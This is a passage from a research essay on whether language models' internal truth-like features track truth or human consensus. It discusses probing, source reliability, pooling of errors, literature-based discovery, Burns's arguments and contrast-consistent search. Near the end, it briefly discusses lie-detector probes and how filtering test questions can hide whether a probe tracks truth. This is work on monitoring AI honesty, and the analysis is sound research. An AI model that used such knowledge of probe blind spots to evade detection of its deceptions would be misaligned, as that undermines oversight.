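The vectors u represent possible outputs, and the vectors e represent inputs. The subject whose correct attribute is y is written g⁻¹(y), and all four coefficients are positive. The first two terms compare the attribute the model has stored with the one it has just read, and the last two do the same for the subjects. If y = g(x), the terms in each pair at least partly cancel, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The network then rescales all its vectors to the same length. This enlarges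 everything else in a true statement's vector, including the signal for the next correct attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones, which it could not do before.

The feature appears late in training. Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. Within about 1,000 batches the model had memorised the table, and it gave the stored attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false first pair. A probe began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements. When the data contained no false examples, the feature never formed in this model. Small transformers went through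 the same two phases when trained on English sentences that the researchers had paired so that both were true or both were false.

Large models trained on ordinary text behave only partly like this. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the average difference between true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again, which shows that the feature affects the output. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for the truth of the preceding sentences scored 0.47 (0.5 is guessing) after 1,000 training steps, 0.75 after 20,000 and 0.83 at the end of training. Over the same period, the share of facts that the model could recall rose from under 1% to 88%, so the two phases overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling produced the feature in Pythia, and they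 present their mechanism as one possible way for it to form.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles with annotated events, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a bridge did not collapse, the collapse would also be labeled "certainly false".

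The feature would track human consensus, weighted by how often people wrote it down, though how it forms is less clear. In their toy world, Ravfogel and colleagues use an arbitrary table g and treat the attribute that most often follows a subject as the true one. If the examples had usually paired France with Rome, the model would have learned the same mechanism, with Rome as the true answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, so the answer stored in a large model is also likely to be a common one. An 1880 model would therefore have stored the ether as what light travels through, and the comparison would mark a sentence saying so as true. A correct denial would count as a mismatch and make the model less confident in its predictions of what the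 writer says next.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model can absorb claims from some sources more strongly than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model learns more from sources whose earlier claims helped it predict other text.

In one experiment, researchers invented aliases for famous people and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz stands for Cleopatra, and the random string "qwerty" names the source. In the first stage, definitions from one source were reliable: they agreed with separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Definitions from a second source contradicted them. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, from both sources.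 It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the reliable source. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference lay in how much it used them to answer questions. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes such results to inference about the source. The model settles on the hypothesis about the source's reliability that best explains the rest of its training data. A finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues complicates this account. When they asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions from a third, previously unseen source than on definitions from the reliable one. They could not explain why, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable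 source more than to trust the reliable one.

The experiment also gives little reason to expect a readable signal of reliability. With the standard word order, linear probes could not identify which source had defined an alias when the model was answering a question about it. Reliability seems to have changed what the model stored without being recorded alongside it. Learned trust might therefore influence a truth-like feature indirectly, by determining which answer the model stores and later compares with what it reads.

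"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. Consistency is a better guide than popularity alone, because a rare source that fits the evidence could outweigh a common one that does not. A model that weighted its sources this way would move from human consensus towards its best estimate of what is true. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrated the effect mostly in fine-tuning. They reproduced it weakly in a small model trained from scratch on a number game, and nobody has shown it in a large model learning from ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which comes somewhat closer to pretraining, found that models trained on documents labelled with their web domain learn to prioritise domains rich in knowledge, though those domains are not necessarily accurate.

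*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models given conflicting claims in a prompt prefer sources with a reputation for credibility, but repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compares vision-language models' trust in particular news outlets with a fact-checking site's ratings. It treats agreement as alignment with one professional standard, not as evidence about which outlets are right. Both papers show that models learn the reputations of sources, which are also human beliefs.

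The claim that the ether exists would do well on both reputation and consistency. The physicists who believed in it had correctly explained interference, diffraction and polarisation, so their books would have helped a model predict a great deal of other text. A model that learned to trust those books for this reason could also accept their false claim about the ether. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the good source was right about 95% of aliases and the bad source was wrong about 95%. The model took up the good source's false definitions more than the bad source's correct ones, even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions and supported the correct ones. Hardly anything written before 1880 contradicted the ether, so a model trained on that writing would have even less reason to reject it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn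 that common misunderstandings could mislead a model by providing support that only seems consistent.

### Truth as the more regular pattern

A model might also favour true claims because they follow rules, while errors are often haphazard. A single rule gives the right answer to every multiplication problem. If people make unrelated mistakes, a model has to memorise each one separately, and a network of limited size might learn the rule instead. On this view, learning to predict text is a form of compression, and true claims are easier to compress than unrelated mistakes.

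Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. He measured

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer i)]

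where the sum covers every wrong answer that the error generator could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in the text would score 50%.

The sum matters because comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer can mislead. If a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, but only as probable as all of them together. The first version of Krestnikov's paper made this mistake. It reported that two competing false rules were much easier to reject than one, because the correct answer was the more probable one in 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

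In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer got a 59.0% share against random errors, a modest preference. Smaller models showed no preference on the same text, though the measure reads too low for them. Against the single false rule, the share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false answers being shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favor the originals, preferring them in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

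Whether a model favours the correct answer seems to depend on whether it can predict the error. In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied the method for choosing each wrong answer in the training text from the same set of possible errors. With a random choice, the correct answer's share was 2 to 7 points above 50%. When the choice depended on one visible digit, which a model can learn to use, the share was about 6 points below 50%. However, the correct answer still beat the specific wrong answer used in the text. Krestnikov could not tell whether the model had shifted towards the false system or had only become less sure of the correct one.

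These results measure the probabilities of written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about activations. They suggest which answer a model is likely to store, and so which answer a truth-like feature might mark as true. That answer would be somewhat closer to the truth than the frequencies in the text if the mistakes were haphazard, but would follow those frequencies if the mistake were shared and systematic. When the false rule appeared in 60% of Krestnikov's texts instead of half, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it appeared in 80%, they preferred it in 90%. In the physics texts of 1880, the ether's share would have been close to 100%.

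Belief in the ether was less orderly than a single false rule, because physicists agreed that the ether existed but disagreed about its properties. It had to be stiff enough to carry light waves, yet thin enough for planets to pass through without slowing. Some thought the Earth dragged the ether along, and others thought the ether stayed at rest. A feature sensitive to regularity might therefore mark "light travels through the ether" as true but give less support to any particular account of the ether's structure. One of Krestnikov's results raises some doubt about whether the feature would mark even that main claim as true. A false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution, and left the other steps correct, lost to the correct answer, which took 55.6%. He does not know why. The ether was also one wrong idea within a mostly correct theory, so it may resemble this exception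 more than the rules that survived.

A model with a cutoff of 1904 would also be trained on Michelson and Morley's result and the proposal by FitzGerald and Lorentz that objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether, which explained why the experiment had detected no such motion. Each addition like this makes the theory longer to describe, so by the compression argument, a model should come to prefer a simpler theory without the ether. Krestnikov tested the general form of this prediction with false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct answer's share did not rise as the rules grew longer. It was 55.6% against the shortest rule and 51.3% against the longest. And his models saw a correct solution to every problem, whereas a model with a 1904 cutoff would have to work out for itself a theory that Einstein published a year later.

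## When text contains more than its authors knew

Text can contain answers to questions that its authors got wrong or never asked, and finding them doesn't always take a feat as extraordinary as deriving relativity from the physics of 1904. When enough people write about the same thing, their independent mistakes cancel out. Writers reveal facts without meaning to. Two documents can together imply something that neither implies alone. A rule learned from familiar cases can give the right answer in a new one. Each of these works only under certain conditions, which determine whether a model's best estimate can differ from human consensus or only from individual people's beliefs.

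### Pooling independent errors

Suppose 101 authors answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.98

where the sum runs from j = 51 to j = 101, and C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose which j authors are right. So a majority of fairly unreliable authors is right about 98% of the time.

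This depends heavily on the authors' errors being independent. Suppose instead that all the authors make the same mistake on 30% of questions and err independently on the rest. To be right 60% of the time overall, each author must be right on about 86% of the remaining questions, and the majority will then be right on nearly all of those. But the majority's overall accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however many authors there are. The 40 or more studies that reported 48 human chromosomes shared an error in this way, so a thousand more with the same error would not have corrected the count.

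In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for the benefits of pooling in chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the next symbol in records of online games, using only games by players rated up to a chosen limit. The training data included moves and results, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three of its levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

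The two successful models beat their sources only when their temperature setting was low. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move, while near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Weak players often play sensibly and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often good. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

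Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under simple assumptions, a model needs a low temperature to outscore the best player in its training data. If all the players contribute equally to the data for every position, a model that fits the data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players would give it. Choosing moves with those probabilities earns the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score.

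They suspect that the third model failed because its sources were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in games by players rated up to 1500 than in the lower-rated games. Pooling games cannot remove a weakness that all the players share. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

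Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested pooling on facts. They invented a network of facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of it. For each fact an expert didn't know, they gave the expert a random false belief of the same type, such as the wrong country. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs expressing the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any given question, while the other 80 were split among many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to the probabilities it gave them (a temperature of 1), accuracy stayed close to 20%.

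In both experiments, someone had already given every answer the models needed to find. No simulated expert knew 80% of the facts, but about 20 experts knew each fact. A truth-like feature that tracked the most common answer would do better than any individual author, but on each question it could still be representing only the most popular human belief.

When the answer is a number, pooling can produce an estimate that no author held. If three surveyors record the height of a hill as 97, 101 and 102 metres, the average is 100. Training a model to predict a fourth surveyor's figure rewards it for concentrating its probability near that average. But if all the surveyors used the same faulty instrument, the average would be wrong too.

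Text can also favour the truth on a question that most people get wrong, if the people who know the answer write more about it. Suppose 90 people share a misconception and write one passage each, while ten others know better and write 20 passages each. The correct answer then appears in 200 of the 290 passages, or 69%, although only a tenth of the people believe it. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derived a condition that must hold if a model is to beat both of them in this way:

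E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

Here r measures how well each expert answers question x, g is the share of the text about x that the expert wrote, and E is the average over questions. In other words, experts must tend to write more about the questions they answer better. In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

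This effect could be stronger in a model that learned which sources are reliable. But favouring experts moves a model's estimate closer to human consensus, not beyond it, so it would not have corrected the belief in the ether.

### Traces that writers leave by accident

What people write depends on more than the beliefs they mean to express. Someone who complains in an online diary about constant thirst, weight loss and getting up at night to urinate may have undiagnosed diabetes. The diary is evidence of the illness even if the writer blames the hot weather. A model can infer a fact like this only if the fact correlates with what the author wrote and the model has some way to learn the correlation. The simplest way is from other texts that record both, in this case texts that mention the symptoms and the diagnosis.

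Painter's remark that his best cells showed only 46 chromosomes was a trace of this kind. A model would still have needed evidence that his best cells were more reliable than everyone else's counts. Text about other species might have provided it, if biologists had described miscounting crowded chromosomes and correcting the count with clearer slides.

Many weak traces can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten independent features of style is 15% more common in blog posts by men than in posts by women. A reader would hardly notice any one of them. But if a post has all ten, and men and women write equally many posts, the odds that a man wrote it are 1.15¹⁰, or about 4 to 1, an 80% probability. A model trained on millions of posts could plausibly pick up such differences.

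Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested one such ability in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They showed a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by a man. The correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. A Llama 3.1 base model reached about 80% accuracy. Five human annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, got 60% on a test set of 100 pairs.

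The base model did not need correct answers as examples. Wen and colleagues used a search that usually starts with random labels for eight examples, then adds and revises labels one at a time. It favours labels that the model can predict from all the others, and it rules out contradictions, such as labelling each of two posts as more likely than the other to be by a man. The model was 79.7% accurate with the labels this search found and 80.5% accurate with correct labels. It did worse with the human annotators' labels, so its ability did not come from copying their judgements.

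The 20-point gap is probably real, since a score on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. But the annotators were not specialists in writing style, and a specialist might have done better. The posts also come from a widely used research collection published in 2006, so the model may have seen some of them in pretraining, along with information about their authors. Wen and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to Llama's training text. They doubt that contamination explains their results, but most of their reasons concern other tasks.

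The result is also limited as evidence about truths beyond human belief, because the bloggers all knew their own gender. The model recovered something they knew but most readers could not see, rather than something nobody knew. The diary of someone with undiagnosed diabetes would be a better test, because the writer does not know about the condition either.

### Combining scattered documents

Sometimes the evidence for a conclusion lies in several publications whose authors never read each other's work. Researchers call the search for such conclusions literature-based discovery. The information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic example in 1986. Some papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, who lose circulation in their fingers in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson connected the two and suggested fish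 oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to materials science in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They used Word2vec, a much simpler method than a modern language model. It gives each word a single vector and trains that vector to predict nearby words, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The researchers trained it on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts and looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity.

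They took 7,663 compounds that had never appeared in an abstract alongside a thermoelectric term, and ranked them by how closely their vectors matched the vector for "thermoelectric". One highly ranked compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, was closely associated with the words "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, most need a band gap, and many also have optoelectronic uses. Taken together, the abstracts therefore contained evidence that the compound might be thermoelectric.

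To test whether such predictions would have worked in the past, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on abstracts published before each year from 2001 to 2018. Compounds in the top 50 were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. CuGaTe₂, now one of the best thermoelectrics known, was in the top five of the version limited to abstracts from before 2009, four years before anyone published it as a thermoelectric.

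This test partly measures what researchers later found interesting, so a method could do well by predicting research trends. A second test used physical calculations of power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The ten highest-ranked compounds with such calculations had an average power factor 3.6 times that of all the candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. So the ranking contained information about the materials as well as about researchers' interests.

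A language model might combine documents in a similar way, but storing two facts does not guarantee that it will put them together. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed facts from two experts. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a person's employer when one expert knows who the employer is and another knows where the employer was born. A model with a billion parameters learned the individual facts almost perfectly, and its training included 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew, as examples of such answers. Yet it answered only 34% of the questions that no expert could answer alone, while simple shortcuts based on which entities and relations occur together would get 20%.

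Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step before answering. This suggests that this route works only if the text contains both facts and the model connects them, which it may not do unless something prompts it to. A probe usually reads the activations for a single sentence, so the model has no chance to write out the missing step.

Models can sometimes make such connections during training itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to places with names such as "City 50337". They included only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so no single document came close to revealing where a place was. After about 5,000 examples for each of five places, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and describe what people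 ate there. Other models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition.

The same model did much worse when researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues take this as evidence that it worked out the answers during fine-tuning rather than when they asked the question. They also report that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures. The two models they mainly studied, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been through post-training, and the researchers gave them thousands of examples of one narrow task. Ordinary pretraining text rarely contains such a concentrated set of clues about a single unknown fact. The models also already knew about Paris, so they only had to attach a new name to a familiar place.

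Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, asked what kind of training data helps a model propose something new. They focused on monofacts, facts that appear exactly once in the data. The monofact rate for N training documents is

μ = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

Good–Turing estimation, an old statistical method, uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a naturalist has seen most of the butterfly species she has recorded only once, there are probably many more to find, but if she has seen each of them dozens of times, there are probably few.

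Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two openly available models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and tested them on materials added by September 2025. They gave each model the material's chemical system (the set of elements in it), its properties and a partial description of its crystal structure, and counted a discovery if the model produced the exact formula. A monofact here was a chemical system that appeared only once in training. The models discovered more materials when the training data contained more monofacts, even when the researchers held the number of different chemical systems constant, so greater variety alone did not explain the effect. The trend disappeared when they trained the models for three or five passes over the same data. A separate experiment on edits to DNA sequences gave the same basic result.

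But false proposals increased as well. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this with a "frontier" of new statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If each statement on the frontier has a probability of truth between α and β, then

α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / false proposals ≤ β / (1 − β)

where both counts are expected values for statements on the frontier. When α and β are both one half, a model can expect one false proposal for each discovery. For such a statement, the model's best estimate would be 0.5 even if the statement later turned out to be true. So a model can produce discoveries without having a truth-like feature that separates them from its errors. These experiments also used fine-tuning on models that had already been through post-training, and the prompts supplied much of the relevant information, so they are only indirect evidence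 about what pretraining provides.

### Applying a learned rule to new cases

A model can infer some facts without any clue specific to the case. Uzunoglu and colleagues repeat Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. That *The Shining* came out in 1977 is an arbitrary fact, which a model could learn only from a record. But a model that knows how decimals work can infer the systematic fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if nobody has compared the two.

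Arithmetic contains more truths than people could ever write down. There are about 8 × 10²³ ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers, so hardly any of these additions can have appeared in text. A model that learned to add from smaller examples could work out almost any of them, even if no person had ever written the answer. To do this, the model must learn the rule for addition instead of memorising examples, and must apply that rule correctly to longer numbers.

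The rule also has to hold in the new case. A model that learned from sound and water that every wave travels through some material might conclude that light travels through an ether, without ever having read about one. Even when a model doesn't rely on what people have said about a particular question, it can still inherit errors from the rules it learned from them.

Mathematics avoids this problem better than most subjects because a proof can establish that a result follows from its assumptions. Uzunoglu and colleagues report two cases in which AI systems contributed to answers on open problems in 2026. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, according to which a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a constant other than zero. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced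 a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. The second concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced a construction for the equations in three dimensions that breaks down after a finite time.

If these results are correct, AI systems can find truths that no human source contained. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is especially persuasive because other people can check the determinant directly and then look for two points that the map sends to the same place, which would prove that the map has no inverse. These checks are valid whether or not the system was imitating a mathematician when it found the map.

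These results do not show that pretraining supplied the answers. Developers give frontier models extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions. The models can also write long chains of reasoning, try many approaches and discard those that fail. Any of these steps could have produced the knowledge that led to the solution. The axioms and definitions in the training text may logically determine whether a conjecture is true, but someone or something still has to derive the answer, so a base model that had learned every relevant definition might not contain it.

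There is some evidence that base models can do more than their usual answers suggest. Wen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yue and others, who found that base models match or even outperform their post-trained versions when both have enough attempts at a problem. On this view, post-training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already reach. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

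1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000. But around 998 of those attempts would be wrong, and somebody would need to pick out a correct one. A rare correct answer does not show that the model has an internal signal marking that answer as true. The 2025 work also predates the systems that contributed to the two results, so it cannot show how much their post-training mattered.

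### Whether the model represents the sentence as true

A model can contain information relevant to a claim without being able to judge whether the claim is true. In the 2019 materials study, Word2vec placed CuGaTe₂ near "thermoelectric", but it had no representation of the sentence "CuGaTe₂ is a good thermoelectric material", so there was no activation for a probe to read. A researcher had to choose the word "thermoelectric", compare the vectors and interpret the closest matches as predictions. A language model does process whole sentences, but it may not use everything it has learned to judge whether they are true.

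Burns expected far more capable models to represent what they take to be true, even for statements that no human could judge. If they did not do this by default, he expected a suitable prompt or a small change in training to be enough. He supported this view with two connected claims.

Burns's first claim is that if a prompt contains correct answers to questions too hard for humans, a model with the knowledge to answer them will also answer similar questions correctly. He expected this because a good predictor should detect that the answers so far have been right. His second claim is that a model that does this will learn to represent truth internally, because whether a speaker's statements are true helps to predict what the speaker will write next, just as the speaker's mood does.

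The first claim could be true because a short run of correct answers can make even a very unlikely author the best explanation of a text. Suppose the model starts with a probability of one in 1,000 that the text comes from a source with superhuman knowledge, and treats any other source as no better than a coin flip at yes-or-no questions. Ten correct answers are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely from the superhuman source, so the probability rises to about one half. After 20 correct answers, it is above 99.9%.

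The calculation assumes that the model can identify the answers as correct. If it has not worked out which answers are right, it cannot distinguish the list from guesses, and the probability stays at one in 1,000. Ordinary pretraining text gives a model little practice at this, because it lacks reliable answers to questions that nobody could answer. The model would have to extend the way it checks ordinary claims to claims that no human could check. Burns's argument is most convincing where the same method of checking works for both kinds of claim, as it does for long sums, and less convincing where the answer depends on combining scattered evidence in a new way.

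Burns put the chance that his prediction was right at about 75–80%, but most of that probability came from cases where prompts or changes in training would be needed. One commenter thought the odds were better than even, at least for some time after models pass human ability, but was not persuaded by the argument. The commenter questioned how simple the representation would be. Even if a model contains the truth in some form, the answer that minimises its training loss might be easier to read out than the true answer.

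Burns's other worry was that a model's knowledge might never be connected to language. His example was MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and other games at a superhuman level. MuZero must contain sophisticated knowledge about Go positions, but it has never learned to relate that knowledge to English sentences. Similarly, a language model could learn that certain complaints tend to precede a diabetes diagnosis and use this to predict the rest of a diary, but fail to apply that knowledge when it reads "the person who wrote this diary has diabetes".

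The experiments on scattered facts give mixed evidence on this worry. Treutlein and colleagues' fine-tuned models could name a city in words after training only on distances, so they connected what they had inferred to language. Abreu and colleagues' model usually failed to combine two facts that it could state separately, unless it wrote down the step between them. Wen and colleagues' search did no better than chance when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. A base model could very probably detect the word, but nothing in the task led the search to that property rather than to the qualities the model usually associates with a good poem.

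## Why standard probes cannot tell truth from human belief

If a model represents whether a sentence is true, it may also represent whether people believe it. Researchers usually either train a probe on labels that people supply or search without labels for a signal that behaves as truth should. Neither method reliably favours truth over human consensus.

### Learning from human labels

Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false, and shared misconceptions lead them to mislabel 20. A probe that reads human consensus matches all 1,000 labels, while a probe that reads the truth matches 980. If each probe gives its answers a probability of 0.99, the average loss is about 0.01 for the consensus probe and 0.10 for the truth probe, so training favours the consensus probe. Testing both probes on new statements would not reveal this problem, because the same people would label those too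 and the consensus probe would score higher again.

Only shared mistakes have this effect. If a labeller had pressed the wrong key 20 times, neither probe would match those labels, and both would score 980.

Now suppose the researchers use only statements so simple that people label them all correctly. This amounts to dropping the 20 mislabelled statements. Both probes match all of the remaining 980 labels, so training on them does not favour either probe. If the researchers instead kept all 1,000 statements and hired better experts, they might cut the shared mistakes from 20 to five, but the truth probe would still match five fewer labels than the other probe. It could match more only if the labels included truths that the writers of the model's training text did not believe. Present-day labellers can supply such labels for a model trained on old text, but not for one trained on present-day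 text. This is one reason some researchers train models to make mistakes on purpose.

When the labels leave a tie, the result depends on how the model encodes the two signals. Consider a simplified activation:

h = a·t·u + b·c·v

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they reject it. The directions u and v are perpendicular and have length one. The positive numbers a and b measure how strongly the model encodes truth and consensus. Suppose that t and c agree on every training statement, and that the researcher subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, as Marks and Tegmark did. Then

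w = 2(a·u + b·v), and so w·h = 2(a²t + b²c)

For a false statement that people believe, the reading is 2(b² − a²). If b is larger than a, the probe classifies the statement as true, even though all its training labels were correct. With a = 1 and b = 2, the reading is 6, compared with 10 for an ordinary true statement. Putting the 20 mislabelled statements back would barely change the probe. It would shrink the a·u part of w by only 4% if the two labels are equally common and the mistakes fall evenly between them. The strength of each encoding can therefore matter much more than a few wrong labels.

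In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025, accepted for EMNLP 2026) argue that most existing probes make a flawed assumption by relying on human labels. Researchers label statements according to human knowledge, but they want the probe to recover the model's knowledge, which may differ. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo." It is false, but if the training text never mentioned Bissau, the model has no knowledge about the sentence for a probe to find. They argue that probes fitted to such labels are systematically biased towards the labellers' choices.

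The probe's score would not reveal this bias. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe separates the activations badly. They built a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and trained the "neither" category on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Across 16 openly available models, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from those for true and false. In some settings, common probes did worse than asking the model directly.

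A category for "neither" helps with claims outside the model's knowledge, but not with mistakes that people share. Nobody has an opinion about Staakess, so statements about it cannot separate truth from consensus, and the labels for the other statements still come from human sources. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. But "correct" means matching the label in the dataset, so a probe that tracks human consensus could also meet the guarantee.

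Filtering the test questions can also hide the difference between truth and human belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* drops any question on which at least one of its three models, answering as the assistant, disagrees with the accepted answer. If the accepted answer were wrong and the model right, the filter would remove a question that could show whether a probe tracks truth or consensus. The paper also notes that existing training sets do not separate the assistant's beliefs from those of other characters, so it is unclear whose beliefs a probe detects.

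### Searching without labels

If human labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and his colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a signal that obeys the logical rule that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

The method starts by turning each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the text x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations. Their most obvious difference is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe p to minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

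[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5. The confidence term, which contains the minimum, prevents that because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

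Burns and his colleagues tested this method on six models and ten question-answering datasets. The method beat zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question directly, without examples, by an average of 4 percentage points. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to output wrong answers.

Paul Christiano, one of the three people who posed the vault problem, was cautious about what the gain meant. He expected a model to represent something very close to the output it is about to produce, so he was not surprised that a probe could match direct prompting, but he thought beating it was more informative. He estimated that contrast-consistent search closed about half of the gap between direct prompting and a probe trained with labels. He found that comparison hard to interpret, though, because labels might also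 teach a probe what the task is.

The method also used some labels. Swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for every question reverses all the answers without changing the loss, so the loss cannot determine which answers are true. Burns and his colleagues chose whichever version scored higher on the labelled test set. Human labels settled only this one yes-or-no choice, but it meant no probe could score below 50%.

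The table compares the four candidates for what a truth-like feature could track, using a model with a 1946 cutoff and the question "Do human cells contain 48 chromosomes?". The probabilities for consensus and the model's best estimate are the same invented ones as before. The last two rows show why the loss needs both terms, since each of those answers does well on one and badly on the other.

| Answer that the probe gives | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total loss |
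|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human consensus in 1946 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Model's best estimate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "False" for both texts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

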